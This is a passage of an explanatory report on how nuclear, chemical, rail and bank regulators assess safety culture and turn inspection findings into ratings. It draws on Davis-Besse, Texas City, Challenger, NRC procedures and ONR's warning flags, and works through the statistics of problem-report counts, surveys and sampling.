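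If the lining had failed, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor, and if the backup systems had then failed too, the core would probably have melted. The NRC required FirstEnergy to get its approval before restarting the plant (NRC, 2002) and did not approve the restart until March 2004.

The task force concluded that the operator, the industry and the NRC could have prevented the damage. It blamed all three for failing to learn from earlier leaks at other plants. It found that the operator had treated symptoms to protect production and accepted faulty equipment for years, and that its managers had asked too few questions. The NRC's *Safety Culture in the ROP* records that FirstEnergy's investigation also found that the company's corrective actions had dealt with symptoms. The task force criticised the NRC for never bringing together what its staff knew about the plant. Its 51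 recommendations were for the agency, whose senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

These judgements benefit from hindsight. The task force acknowledged that many of the symptoms revealed little on their own, and a busy inspector could reasonably have accepted any one of the operator's explanations. Accepting them is harder to excuse after May 1999, when the repair that should have stopped the clogging failed to do so.

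The NRC revised procedure 71152 in 2003 to give more attention to long-standing problems. It rejected GAO's advice to develop a way to spot early signs of declining safety, because it thought doing so would involve it in managing the plants. GAO answered that it only wanted the NRC to analyse data for changes in how operators performed. GAO has the better argument, since the NRC's inspectors already had much of the data at Davis-Besse and could have analysed it without telling anyone how to run the plant.

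### When the number of reports rises

If a plant's staff write 300 problem reports one year and 450 the next, equipment may be failing more often, or people may have become more willing to report. The number of reports is the number of problems multiplied by the share that people report, so a regulator can't tell from the total alone which has changed.

An inspector can estimate the share of problems recorded in the programme by walking through the plant, listing defects without looking at the records, and then checking how many are already in the programme. If 30 per cent are there in the first year, when the programme has 300 recorded problems, the plant has roughly 300 ÷ 0.30 = 1,000 problems. If the share rises to 45 per cent in the second year, when 450 are recorded, the estimate is still 1,000 (450 ÷ 0.45), so reporting has improved. If the share is still 30 per cent, the estimate rises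 to 1,500 (450 ÷ 0.30) and the plant is probably getting worse.

This method needs a long list of defects. With 40 each year, a rise from 30 to 45 per cent could easily be due to chance, but with 200 it would be fairly convincing. Inspectors and staff also tend to notice the same obvious faults, so the method usually underestimates the number of hidden ones. The comparison between years is more reliable if the inspector searches the same way each time.

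The inspector should also check which kinds of report have increased. When reporting improves, most of the increase should be in minor faults and near misses, because people were already reporting the obvious, serious failures. An increase in unplanned shutdowns or failed bench tests is more worrying, because these leave records even if nobody chooses to write a report. The inspector should also ask whether the reporting process has changed, because a new app or a lower reporting threshold can suddenly increase the total.

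Workers who have lost confidence in the programme may complain to the regulator instead. The NRC treats a sudden rise in these complaints as a warning sign, for example when a plant's total reaches at least twice the industry average.

The NRC tells its inspectors to consider whether a department that reports few problems has set its threshold for reporting too high. If one maintenance workshop writes 200 reports a year and a similar one on the same site writes 15, the inspector should visit the second and ask its staff what they do when they find something broken.

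## Assessing safety culture

When a workshop reports few problems, its staff may think reporting is pointless, or a supervisor may discourage it. The reports won't show which, so assessors interview staff and watch them work. They look for habits that many people share. One fitter may skip a check because he is having a bad day, but skipping it is part of the culture if a whole crew does it and tells newcomers not to bother.

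An inspector can see only part of a culture directly. Shaw (2021), in *Influencing improvements in safety culture using qualitative research methods*, compares culture to an iceberg, using a model based on the psychologist Edgar Schein's work. Behaviour, signs and slogans are above the water, and the organisation's professed values are just below it. Much deeper are assumptions that people take for granted and rarely mention, for example that a good shift never stops production. Inspectors have to infer these assumptions from what they can see, and contradictions are a useful clue. ONR's *Organisational culture guide for inspectors*, reissued in June 2026, gives the example of a company that lists integrity among its values but where an inspector finds people hiding safety information.

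### What a survey average can hide

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to ask everybody, but the average result can hide a problem in a small group. Suppose a site with 400 staff asks whether people can report a problem without fear of the consequences. Among 380 of them, 87 per cent of answers are favourable, but in a maintenance crew of 20, only 45 per cent are. The site average is (380 × 87 + 20 × 45) ÷ 400, or 84.9 per cent, only about two points lower than it would be without the crew. Even if none of the crew's answers were favourable, the average would be almost 83 per cent, and a manager with a target of 80 per cent would see nothing wrong. The crew's answers matter more than the average if it maintains the emergency pumps.

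The obvious remedy is to report the results crew by crew. In the crew of 20, a score of 45 per cent on one yes-or-no question means nine favourable answers. If its members felt the same as everybody else, the chance of nine or fewer would be about 1 in 100,000, so the difference is almost certainly real. Smaller crews are harder to judge. Under the same assumption, a crew of five has a nearly 2 per cent chance of giving two or fewer favourable answers, so at a site with 80 such crews, one or two can be expected to score that badly by luck alone. A supervisor can also guess who said what in a crew of five, so companies often withhold results for very small groups. This protects the staff, but the assessor then has to visit those crews in person.

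People who don't return the form can distort the result too. If six of the 11 unhappy members of the maintenance crew throw theirs away, the crew's score rises from 45 to 64 per cent.

The NRC doesn't run surveys in its own culture assessments, but its inspectors check the operator's. They look for questions that are leading or ask about two things at once. For example, someone whose manager values safety but doesn't listen can't accurately answer "My manager values safety and listens to me". The inspectors check that the operator tested the questions beforehand, that the night shift had an equal chance to take part, and that supervisors left the room after any introduction. They also ask whether the analysts guarded against mistaking chance differences for real ones, and what the staff thought of the survey.

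### Texas City

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, shows what can happen when managers rely on the wrong measure. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a process unit overfilled a distillation tower. The level gauge was wrong, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Flammable liquid overflowed into a drum with a stack open to the air, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people, who were working in or near temporary office trailers, and injured more than 170 others.

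An independent panel found that BP had mistaken its falling rate of personal injuries for a sign of acceptable process safety, CBS News reported. American companies usually calculate this rate as the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 people. If a refinery's staff work 4 million hours a year and have 40 injuries, mostly falls, cuts and strains, its rate is 2.0. If better boots and handrails reduce the injuries to 20, the rate falls to 1.0. A broken alarm on a distillation tower would not affect the rate unless the tower overflowed and injured someone.

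The staff had given a better warning. In late 2004 the refinery's manager hired the consultants Telos Group to study its safety culture. They interviewed more than 100 people and collected about 1,000 questionnaires. Their January 2005 report described an unusual fear among hourly workers that they could die at work, and named production pressure, lack of time and understaffing as major causes of accidents at the site. The explosion came two months later. Managers had time to ask workers what they were afraid of and to check the riskiest jobs before they went ahead, though not to change the culture. A culture survey also can't identify which alarm is broken.

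The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent panel with full access to data, corporate records and employee interviews. Former secretary of state James Baker chaired the 11-member panel, which included a union safety specialist, a psychologist and the former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. BP paid for the work, which raises the same concern as when a plant chooses its own auditor, but the CSB had asked for the panel and set its minimum scope, and the report was public. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) said it had let BP comment on the report's factual accuracy but was solely responsible for its content.

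*Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez et al., 2011) lists the Baker panel's methods as interviews, refinery visits, a survey and a review of documents. The survey covered all five of BP's American refineries and drew more than 7,000 responses. The answers differed in two ways that a company-wide average would have hidden: workers at Cherry Point, in Washington State, gave the most favourable answers, and managers tended to have a better opinion of process safety than operators and mechanics did.

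The panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's U.S. refineries, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's U.S. Refineries* quotes a panel statement that each refinery had tolerated serious departures from safe operating practice. The panel made ten recommendations, including that an independent monitor report to BP's board for five years. The CSB also wanted BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety and adopt new measures of safety performance.

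The panel warned that years without a process accident can make people complacent, and that "People can forget to be afraid." At Texas City, this seems to have been truer of the managers than of the hourly workers, who had told the consultants that they were afraid.

The panel's evidence is better than that of an inquiry that studies only the site of an accident, because four of the five refineries it surveyed had not had a recent disaster. But it surveyed only BP refineries, so it could not establish whether BP's culture was unusually bad, though it suspected that other companies had similar weaknesses.

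### How the NRC assesses a plant's culture

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) itself assesses a plant's safety culture only after the plant's performance has seriously declined. Its method, set out in attachment 02 to inspection procedure 95003 (last revised in April 2025), covers ten traits of a healthy culture, including how leaders act, how people make decisions, whether they question what they see and whether they feel free to raise concerns.

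The assessors first consider the faults that prompted their visit to the plant. Not every fault comes from a weak safety culture, so they judge for themselves whether a weakness in any trait of that culture contributed. They also review a third party's assessment done for the operator. If it found problems in the engineering department, for example, they may plan more interviews there.

They then ask for documents, including:

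- reports on the plant's culture, leadership and morale from the past five years
- a year's minutes of senior managers' meetings, including those that set budgets
- a sample of staff performance reviews, with names removed
- the basis for managers' pay and bonuses
- memos and emails about recent reorganisations
- training materials on safety culture, with attendance records.

Assessors compare what a company rewards with what it says it values. Suppose the company's guidance tells supervisors to give safety and production equal weight in performance reviews. If 18 of 20 reviews praise someone for meeting the schedule and only two mention safety, staff have probably noticed that production counts for more.

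Evidence about staff attitudes is easy to misuse. The NRC tells assessors to disregard staff's dislike of a particular manager's style, and to disregard low morale unless it contributes significantly to weaknesses in the safety culture. This is sensible, because morale may not show how carefully people work, and staff who resent their pay, for example, may still be careful.

The NRC selects people for interviews and focus groups at random from the staff lists, including contractors. It plans to interview about 20 per cent of workers and supervisors in the departments closest to the original faults and about 10 per cent in the other main departments. It also interviews every department head and all the managers above them.

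It samples each department separately so that it doesn't miss small groups. If assessors drew 40 names from the whole 400-person site described earlier, they would have about a 12 per cent chance of missing the unhappy crew of 20. Sampling the crew separately at 10 per cent guarantees two of its members, which is still very few. The assessors therefore need the operator's survey and the plant's records to decide where to look harder.

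A focus group lasts 90 to 120 minutes. The assessors check that the people in the room are the ones they selected and question any substitutes. They ask any supervisor who has joined a group of workers to leave. They explain that they will try not to attribute remarks to individuals, but that the others in the room will hear what each person says. Groups can be lively and efficient, but a few people may dominate, and others may feel they have to agree. The NRC advises against focus groups for sensitive subjects or where work groups are in conflict. A private interview is better in those cases, though the assessors can't rely on what one person says until another source supports it.

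Many of the suggested questions ask for an example. One asks whether the person has the authority to stop work, whether they have used it in the past year, and how their colleagues and managers reacted. Another asks where the person would go to raise a safety issue. The assessor should know all the routes but not mention them, because someone who has to be reminded of the confidential reporting office is unlikely to use it.

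Assessors observe ordinary work, such as shift handovers, planning meetings and maintenance jobs, using a checklist of no more than 15 items. They might note whether a junior person asked a senior one a question, whether anybody admitted a mistake and how the others reacted. Beforehand, two assessors watch several of the same activities and settle any differences in how they use the checklist. Assessors keep the checklists they left blank, so that the count includes meetings where nothing relevant happened.

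When observation is the main evidence on a trait, the NRC wants assessors to observe at least 25 activities in a week. Fifteen may be enough when observation supplements other methods. A habit that appears in one meeting out of ten has about a 93 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 25 meetings, and a 79 per cent chance in 15. But people may avoid awkward subjects while an assessor is in the room.

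In an event study, one or two assessors can follow a single event in depth, such as a disciplinary case that everybody on the site knows about. They read the documents, interview those involved and, if the case is still open, attend the meetings. They might find that a company which encourages people to speak up has just punished somebody who did. One case can't show how common such punishment is, but it may explain why people in several focus groups suddenly went quiet.

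### Two methods and two assessors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires assessors to examine each safety culture trait by at least two methods, and at least two people must collect the information independently. It calls an insight *valid* if different methods give consistent results, and *reliable* if different assessors reach consistent results.

Suppose two assessors each talk to a different group of mechanics, and both groups say that nobody challenges the work schedule. The finding is reliable in the NRC's sense, but it comes from a single method. If the assessors then observe 25 planning meetings and see a mechanic question the schedule in only two, the finding is also valid. If mechanics had objected in 20 of the meetings, the assessors would need to find out why the two methods gave different results, perhaps by interviewing more people or reading the minutes of earlier meetings.

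Researchers usually use "valid" in a stricter sense, to mean that a method measures what it claims to measure. Agreement between methods is good evidence of validity only if the methods don't share the same error. If managers have coached the whole site, people may give the expected answers in the focus groups and behave well in the meetings, and both methods will give the wrong result. Two assessors with the same training may also overlook the same problem. Documents written before anyone knew about the assessment are the best protection against coaching.

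Three patterns concern the NRC most:

- senior managers behave in ways that conflict with any of the traits
- one critical department, such as operations or maintenance, is weak in several traits
- most departments show some weakness in several traits.

The second pattern allows for the problem of the hidden crew, at least for large departments. The assessors record these patterns as contributors to the plant's poor performance and do not give the plant a culture score. For example, they might state that weak decision-making in operations contributed to a particular decline in reactor safety.

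### Warning flags in Britain

Britain's ONR doesn't normally carry out a full culture assessment, because it holds the operator responsible for safety and expects it to examine its own culture. Instead, its inspectors note small signs of the culture during their ordinary work. An untidy storage area alone would not justify a formal finding, but several such signs noted by different inspectors may show a pattern.

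ONR groups the signs under nine "warning flags", which it drew from research on major accidents. It gives good and bad examples of each, some of which are shortened below.

| Flag | Warning sign | Good sign |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency and overconfidence | Managers say their performance figures prove that nothing needs to change | Managers update indicators that have stopped telling them anything |
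| Compromised decision-making | The loudest person's view prevails | Senior rank doesn't decide a technical question |
| Ineffective regulator relations | The operator argues over findings, or accepts every recommendation without question | The operator examines the evidence and returns with a considered answer |
| Deviation from standards | People walk past routine rule-breaking | Workers challenge their leaders' behaviour |
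| Impaired sharing and isolationism | The site claims to be too special for outside standards | Staff compare their site with others to find its weaknesses |
| Poorly managed change | Managers announce a change first and assess its risks afterwards | The plan covers the transition as well as the end result |
| Missed learning | Investigators stop at human error | Investigators look for what led to the error |
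| Inconsistent leadership | Leaders talk about safety mainly after something has gone wrong | Leaders praise safe behaviour even when it costs money |
| Lack of personal ownership | People don't report faults because they expect nothing to happen | People can get a bad procedure changed |

The third flag is unusual because it also applies to the regulator. The relationship between regulator and operator can be too friendly as well as too hostile, and an operator that does whatever ONR suggests may have stopped managing its own risks.

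Inspectors record good signs as well as bad, so that the record isn't biased towards problems. From time to time, the site inspector or a specialist in leadership and management sorts the signs and looks for trends and for differences between parts of a large site. ONR may then plan a closer inspection, give the operator more attention or discuss the pattern with its senior managers. Under the guide, inspectors should not call a culture good or poor, because the signs alone can't support either judgement. They should instead give examples and ask questions such as "Does your culture support safe and secure operations? How do you know?"

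Sugden (2024), an ONR inspector, describes in *Using Cultural “Warning Flags” within the Office for Nuclear Regulation* how ONR tried out the method. At a monthly meeting, about 20 inspectors and assessors working at two licensed sites reported what they had noticed, producing around 30 observations a month. After about six months, five inspectors printed the observations on yellow sticky notes, placed each one under a flag and searched for patterns. Some parts of the sites showed good habits, while others showed more warning signs.

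Inspectors had recorded no observations under some flags. This might have meant that all was well, that inspectors weren't looking at those subjects or that the flags were irrelevant, so ONR considered whether its own inspections were adequate. Davis-Besse helped to inspire the method, because the NRC's inspectors there had most of the facts but never put them together. A monthly meeting with a common list of subjects makes that mistake less likely.

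The trial shows that inspectors can use the flags and find them helpful, but it did not test the flags' accuracy. The five inspectors settled doubtful cases by discussion, so their agreement can't show whether five others would have sorted the notes the same way. The flags also come from accident investigations, which, as described earlier, are biased towards finding organisational faults.

### Blue hats and white hats

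When there are signs of a problem, ONR may do a targeted assessment of one or two aspects of a site's safety culture. Shaw gives the example of a site where people kept breaking safety rules. ONR inspectors ran interviews and focus groups there in 2018. Staff thought managers cared about safety but cared more about keeping to the programme, and most participants were actively disengaged from their work.

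The operator tried to improve matters, and ONR returned towards the end of 2020. By then, the inspectors had received three days' training in research methods. They ran separate focus groups for front-line workers, first-line managers, middle managers, union safety representatives and staff who promoted culture change, because people speak more freely among colleagues of the same grade. They avoided relying on volunteers, since those who don't volunteer often hold the most revealing views. They also observed day and back shifts, and one inspector attended the site's induction courses.

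Workers told the inspectors that managers now gave safety more prominence. But people still spoke of "the blue hats" (workers) and "the white hats" (managers), after the colour of their helmets. Nobody had asked about helmets, but the inspectors noticed the phrase when they read the transcripts together, and they made the division between the two groups a main finding. A questionnaire written in advance would probably not have revealed this division.

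The evidence of improvement is weaker than the evidence of the division. The first assessment was less rigorous, so a difference between the two may partly reflect the change in method. The pandemic reduced attendance at some of the groups, and the inspectors were not sure they had heard everything people had to say. Two inspectors and an employee of the operator had worked on both assessments. They knew what had changed since 2018, but they had reason to hope for improvement because they had spent two years encouraging it.

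### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

A more serious limit of interviews is that people can't report a problem they no longer see as one. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind this the *normalisation of deviance*. An organisation finds a reason to accept a departure from its own standards, and no harm follows. The accepted departure then becomes the new standard, so the next, slightly larger departure seems small.

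Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found that it had after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, calculated that the rings could survive more damage than they had seen, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with damaged rings, the engineers went through a similar process. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment.

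The night before the launch, forecasters predicted freezing weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below about 12°C, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

In that discussion, people compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings and saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later included the flights without damage. All four flights at about 17°C or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

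Vaughan argued that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had largely followed the rules, and that years of reasonable-looking decisions had changed what they regarded as normal. Many people had concluded instead that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Vaughan's critics can point out that some engineers saw the danger the night before the launch and protested, so the risk did not seem normal to everyone. Both accounts may be partly right, since production pressure makes it easier to accept a convenient explanation. An assessor needs to know which applies, because a company can punish deliberate rule-breaking, but punishment won't help people who believe they are obeying the rules.

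Seven more astronauts died when the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, 17 years after the Challenger accident. Sugden lists the weaknesses that investigators found relevant to both accidents, including a failure to learn, poor communication, and safety and engineering staff who lacked authority and independence. That these weaknesses were relevant again after 17 years suggests how hard it is for an organization to retain such lessons.

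An assessor can look for normalised deviance by collecting every version of an operating limit and asking what evidence justified each change. Suppose a pump's procedure once allowed no oil leak, then one drop a minute, then five, then 20. If an engineer tested the seal before each change, the new limits may be sound. If the only reason each time was that the pump had kept running, the operator has treated luck as evidence that the limits were safe. Frequent filter changes had become routine in a similar way at Davis-Besse. New recruits and contractors from other sites are also worth interviewing, because they may still remember which practices surprised them.

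### Is culture too vague to regulate?

A company can't easily rebut the charge that its staff have the wrong assumptions. Two inspectors may disagree about the same meeting, and neither can prove the other wrong. Sugden reports that when ONR consulted the nuclear industry and other regulators on its draft guide, some asked whether inspectors had the skills to use the flags and how they would avoid bias. Others thought the guide was too negative.

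Regulators mostly keep their assessments of culture separate from punishment. The NRC's 2011 policy statement on safety culture explains what the agency expects of the companies it regulates, but it is not a regulation, so the NRC can't penalise a plant simply for falling short of it. The agency can still enforce its rules against retaliation, or act when a plant fails to correct a serious fault. In Britain, too, ONR notes that it may be able to enforce the law where a poor culture leads to a breach of a licence condition. The breach justifies the penalty, and the regulator uses evidence about culture to decide where to look and to explain why breaches recur.

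This is fair to operators, but an operator whose safety habits are getting worse while it stays within the rules may face nothing stronger than a difficult conversation. Making the statement binding would probably not help much, because operators would have a strong reason to produce evidence of good culture, and staff would have a reason to be careful about what they told the regulator. Shaw acknowledges a similar tension in ONR's research. If inspectors uncover something that may need enforcement, they stop the research and deal with it, but try not to discourage others from speaking openly.

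The other common complaint is that an operator can fake a good safety culture, and for a week it can. Managers can tidy the site, mention safety at every meeting and remind staff of the right answers, and the NRC publishes its sample questions. ONR's flags are harder to prepare for, because inspectors collect them over months, during visits that appear to be about something else. The NRC relies more on comparing what people say with what they have done. For example, if a manager claims that anyone may stop a job, an assessor can check the shift log.

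## Turning findings into a rating and a regulatory response

Inspectors may finish an assessment having found a failed pump, a dozen late work orders and a maintenance crew that doesn't trust its supervisor. The regulator then has to decide how serious these findings are together and how to respond. It can ask senior staff for an overall judgement, apply a rule written in advance, or rate how well developed the operator's management is on a scale.

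### An overall judgement

From 1980 to 1998 the NRC graded American nuclear plants under the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), which it set up after Three Mile Island. Every year or two, a board of NRC managers reviewed a plant's inspection results and graded it from 1 (superior) to 3 (acceptable) in several areas. In SALP's last years these were operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support.

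A board could consider things no rule had anticipated, such as engineers who had stopped asking awkward questions. But two boards might grade the same plant differently, and an operator with a 2 could not easily tell what would have earned it a 1. The grades influenced how much inspection a plant received, but no rule specified the response to each grade. Davis-Besse got good grades in its last assessment, when acid was already collecting on its reactor head.

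The NRC suspended the scheme in 1998 and replaced it in April 2000. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), people had come to see the old ratings as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency.

### Colours and columns

Under the replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC grades individual problems instead of the management as a whole. It divides safety and security into seven areas, called cornerstones, such as preventing events that could start an accident and keeping emergency equipment ready. It gives each inspection finding a colour, from Green for very low significance through White and Yellow to Red.

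For most faults in reactor safety equipment, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage. An increase of less than 1 in a million is Green, up to 1 in 100,000 is White, up to 1 in 10,000 is Yellow, and anything higher is Red. Areas such as security need other criteria. The operator also reports performance indicators every quarter, and these get colours too. For instance, more than three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of reactor operation turns one indicator White.

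The colour therefore reflects what a fault could have led to rather than how badly people behaved. If a fitter skips a check on a minor pump, the finding may be Green, while the same lapse on an emergency generator could result in a White or Yellow finding.

The colours together determine the plant's column in a table called the Action Matrix. The thresholds below come from the NRC's manual chapter *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, issued on 14 May 2026.

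| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Normal inspections |
| 2 | Any number of other White results | Inspectors review the operator's analysis of the causes and its corrective actions |
| 3 | One Yellow result | A deeper inspection, which also considers safety culture, and a public meeting with the head of the NRC region |
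| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | A broad inspection, a culture assessment, written commitments and a meeting with the NRC's commissioners |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | An order to shut down |

A finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors presented it to the operator until the operator has satisfied the follow-up inspection. Repairing the equipment isn't enough to remove it, so the operator has a reason to find the cause as well as replace the part.

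Unlike the other columns, the last one, which is the most drastic step in the matrix, depends on judgement rather than a count of colours. The manual gives examples of what could lead to it, including a pattern of management controls failing to stop serious problems from recurring, but the NRC's leaders have to decide whether they still trust the operator.

### Three White findings at one plant

Suppose NRC inspectors find three faults at a plant in one year. In February they find an emergency generator that would not have started, in May a cooling pump with the wrong bearing, and in August a battery that would have run down too soon. All three findings are White, belong to the same cornerstone, and are still open in August.

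Until 2015, the NRC put a plant in column 3 if it had two White results in one cornerstone, and it then raised the threshold to three. On 26 January 2026, the NRC's commissioners decided that no number of White results should put a plant in column 3, and that White findings the operator identified itself should not count in the matrix.

| Situation | Until 2015 | 2015 to January 2026 | Under the 2026 rules |
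|---|---|---|---|
| The generator and pump only | Column 3 | Column 2 | Column 2 |
| All three faults | Column 3 | Column 3 | Column 2 |
| All three, but the operator found the battery fault | Column 3 | Column 3 | Column 2 |
| All three, and the operator found them all | Column 3 | Column 3 | Column 1 |

Under the rules in force from 2015, the plant would have entered column 3 on 1 July, the start of the quarter containing the August finding. A team would have checked for itself whether the safety culture had contributed to the faults. Under the new rules, the plant stays in column 2, where inspectors review the operator's explanation, including its account of what the three faults have in common.

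NRC staff argued that a White finding has limited significance of its own and that the response should match it. They noted that no plant had reached column 3 through accumulated White results since 2015. That record is reassuring about the effect of dropping the rule, but it also means that doing so would have saved no column 3 inspections in those ten years.

Treating White findings separately can understate their combined risk. If each of the three faults adds 2 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage, their sum is 6 in a million, still in the White range. If each adds 8 in a million, the sum is 24 in a million, which would be Yellow for a single fault. The true figure could be higher still if the faults existed at the same time, because a plant may need the generator, pump and battery in the same emergency. Counting White findings was a crude way to allow for this. Calculating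 their combined risk would be better, though it would miss a shared cause such as poor supervision.

Staff acknowledged that a plant might stay in column 2 too long, which would delay closer scrutiny, and that leaving out the operator's own findings could mask a decline. They also expected arguments over who had found a fault first. By their rough estimate, operators could have claimed credit for about a fifth of the White findings made between 2015 and 2024. The incentive is still sensible, since a regulator wants operators to look for faults before an emergency reveals them.

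Some evidence suggests that the earlier change had already delayed scrutiny. The NRC's *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (2023) identified two sites that would have entered column 3 under the pre-2015 rule but stayed in column 2. Both had unusually many findings linked to human performance. One plant had three White results in a cornerstone within four years, followed by a Yellow one. The reviewers thought an earlier culture assessment might have prevented some of the later problems. Other staff and managers disagreed, arguing that the NRC had deliberately raised the threshold for all closer scrutiny, including culture assessments.

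When the response prescribed by the matrix looks wrong, the NRC can increase or reduce its inspections, but it can't change the plant's column. The agency's senior executive has to approve the departure and tell the commissioners, and the NRC publishes the reasons. A regional manager who is worried about a plant with five White findings can therefore still ask for more inspections, but now has to argue for them as an exception, when the rules would once have required them.

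### Broader labels and fewer inspection hours

Inspectors also label a finding with its likely cause where they can. These "cross-cutting" labels are meant to reveal habits that affect several parts of a plant, such as rushing work or failing to follow up on known faults. Inspectors used to choose from 23 labels. Since the January 2026 decision, they choose from three: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and whether staff feel free to raise concerns.

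A plant now has a cross-cutting theme if it receives at least 20 human-performance findings in 12 months, or 12 about how it identifies and fixes problems. In the third area, one finding can be enough if it affected more than one person. If a theme in either of the first two areas persists for three assessments in a row, the NRC opens a formal cross-cutting issue, which can lead to a request for a culture assessment.

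Staff wanted broader labels because many events have several causes and inspectors were spending time arguing over which label fitted best. Since 2015, plants had also reached the threshold for a broad area 12 times, compared with six times for a specific label. But the broader labels lose some detail. Under the old system, six findings with the same specific label made a theme. Now a plant with seven findings about people ignoring procedures has no theme unless it also has 13 other human-performance findings.

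The thresholds also look high given the NRC's own figures. In its 2023 review, the agency examined plants in column 1 over 15 years. Of those with 14 or more human-performance findings in a year, 42 per cent moved to a higher column the next year, compared with 18 per cent of the rest. For problem-solving, the figures were 43 per cent of plants with six or more findings and 17 per cent of the others. Many plants at greater risk of decline would therefore fall short of the 20 human-performance findings or 12 problem-solving findings needed for a theme. The comparison is limited because the NRC's inspectors supplied both the early findings and much of the evidence for the later ratings.

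The commissioners told staff to reconsider the thresholds. Another decision, on 25 March 2026, makes this more important because it set a stricter standard for recording a minor problem as a finding. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) acknowledges that inspectors will document fewer findings of very low significance. If the thresholds stay the same, plants will be less likely to reach them even if their habits don't improve.

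The March decision also completed a cut of about 38 per cent in routine inspection hours. For a site with two reactors, a cut of that size would reduce the standard estimate from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250. The NRC's figure includes savings made in 2025 and security savings that were then only proposed. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, instead gives 38 per cent for safety inspections and 50 per cent for security.

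Visiting teams will spend much less time on the corrective-action programme. The team inspection used to take about 250 hours every two years. The version of the procedure issued on 1 September allows 64 to 81 hours every three years (NRC, 2026), which cuts the hours per year by about four-fifths. Staff had proposed abolishing the team visit and moving its work into smaller yearly checks, even though inspections of these programmes produced more findings than any others. The commissioners kept the visit but reduced the team from four people to two. They cut engineering inspections further than staff had proposed, choosing one every three years instead of every year, with a review of the results after two years.

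Congress and the president had both pressed for change. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the NRC to look for more efficient ways to inspect, and an executive order in May 2025 told it to reduce unnecessary burdens. But the agency also based its case on better performance by the industry:

- The yearly number of events that could have led towards core damage fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years.
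- Unplanned reactor shutdowns since 2020 were running at about half the rate of 2000 to 2004, despite a slight recent rise.
- Findings more serious than Green averaged about 70 per cent fewer a year from 2015 than before, partly because the NRC had revised its security thresholds.

The first two trends are good evidence of improvement, because a reactor shutdown occurs whether or not an inspector is present. They don't show how much inspection is needed to keep performance at this level, and NRC staff acknowledged that they couldn't calculate an exact relationship between the two. The inspections may have caused part of the improvement.

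The NRC may notice a decline too late. If inspectors now take an average of 12 months to recognise a deteriorating plant, and their chance of recognising it is proportional to their hours, a 38 per cent cut in hours would lengthen the average to 12 ÷ 0.62, or about 19 months. The real delay should be shorter if the NRC has cut the least useful hours, as it intended, and at least two resident inspectors will stay at each site. But a fall in the number of findings will no longer be good evidence that the plants are improving, since fewer hours and a higher threshold for recording problems would also reduce the number. Unplanned shutdowns and near misses will be a better guide, though they come later than the small faults an inspector might have caught.

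### A maturity scale for railways

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), grades management directly using the Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3), which it developed with the rail industry. RM3 describes five levels of performance for each of 26 criteria, including leadership, staff competence, control of contractors and management of change. Assessors choose the level whose description best fits what they have seen.

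The table gives ORR's names for the levels. The examples apply them to relief-valve testing and are not ORR's own.

| Level | What an assessor might find |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Testing depends on one fitter who remembers which valves are due |
| 2. Managed | Each workshop has a schedule, but the schedules differ and some are out of date |
| 3. Standardised | The whole company uses one sound method, and people follow it |
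| 4. Predictable | Engineers use test results to foresee failures and adjust the intervals |
| 5. Excellence | The company keeps looking for better methods, including in other industries |

A manager who receives a level 2 rating on ORR's scale can read the description of level 3 to see what to work on. An NRC colour doesn't provide that guidance. The scale also gives a company that already complies with the law a reason to improve. ORR can use the results to choose where to inspect, but a high level doesn't excuse a breach of the law, and no level triggers a penalty by itself.

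Averaging a company's levels across the criteria can hide a weak spot. A company at level 3 on all 26 criteria has the same average as one at level 4 on half of them and level 2 on the rest, even if the second company's weak areas include control of the contractors who maintain its brakes. Averaging also assumes that the step from level 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, though nothing in the level descriptions supports this.

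RM3 still depends on judgement, as the old NRC grades did. The written descriptions reduce disagreement, but two assessors may still differ over whether a method is really standard across a company. Such differences do less harm when regulators use the result to discuss improvement than when they use it to decide whether a plant may operate.

### Grading the managers of banks

American bank supervisors have given management a grade of its own since 1979. Their rating system is called CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each from 1 (best) to 5 and then give the bank an overall grade. They give management special weight in the overall grade, which isn't an average of the six. The management grade covers the board's oversight, the bank's internal controls and audits, and the bank's response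 to examiners' criticism. Supervisors keep the ratings confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank.

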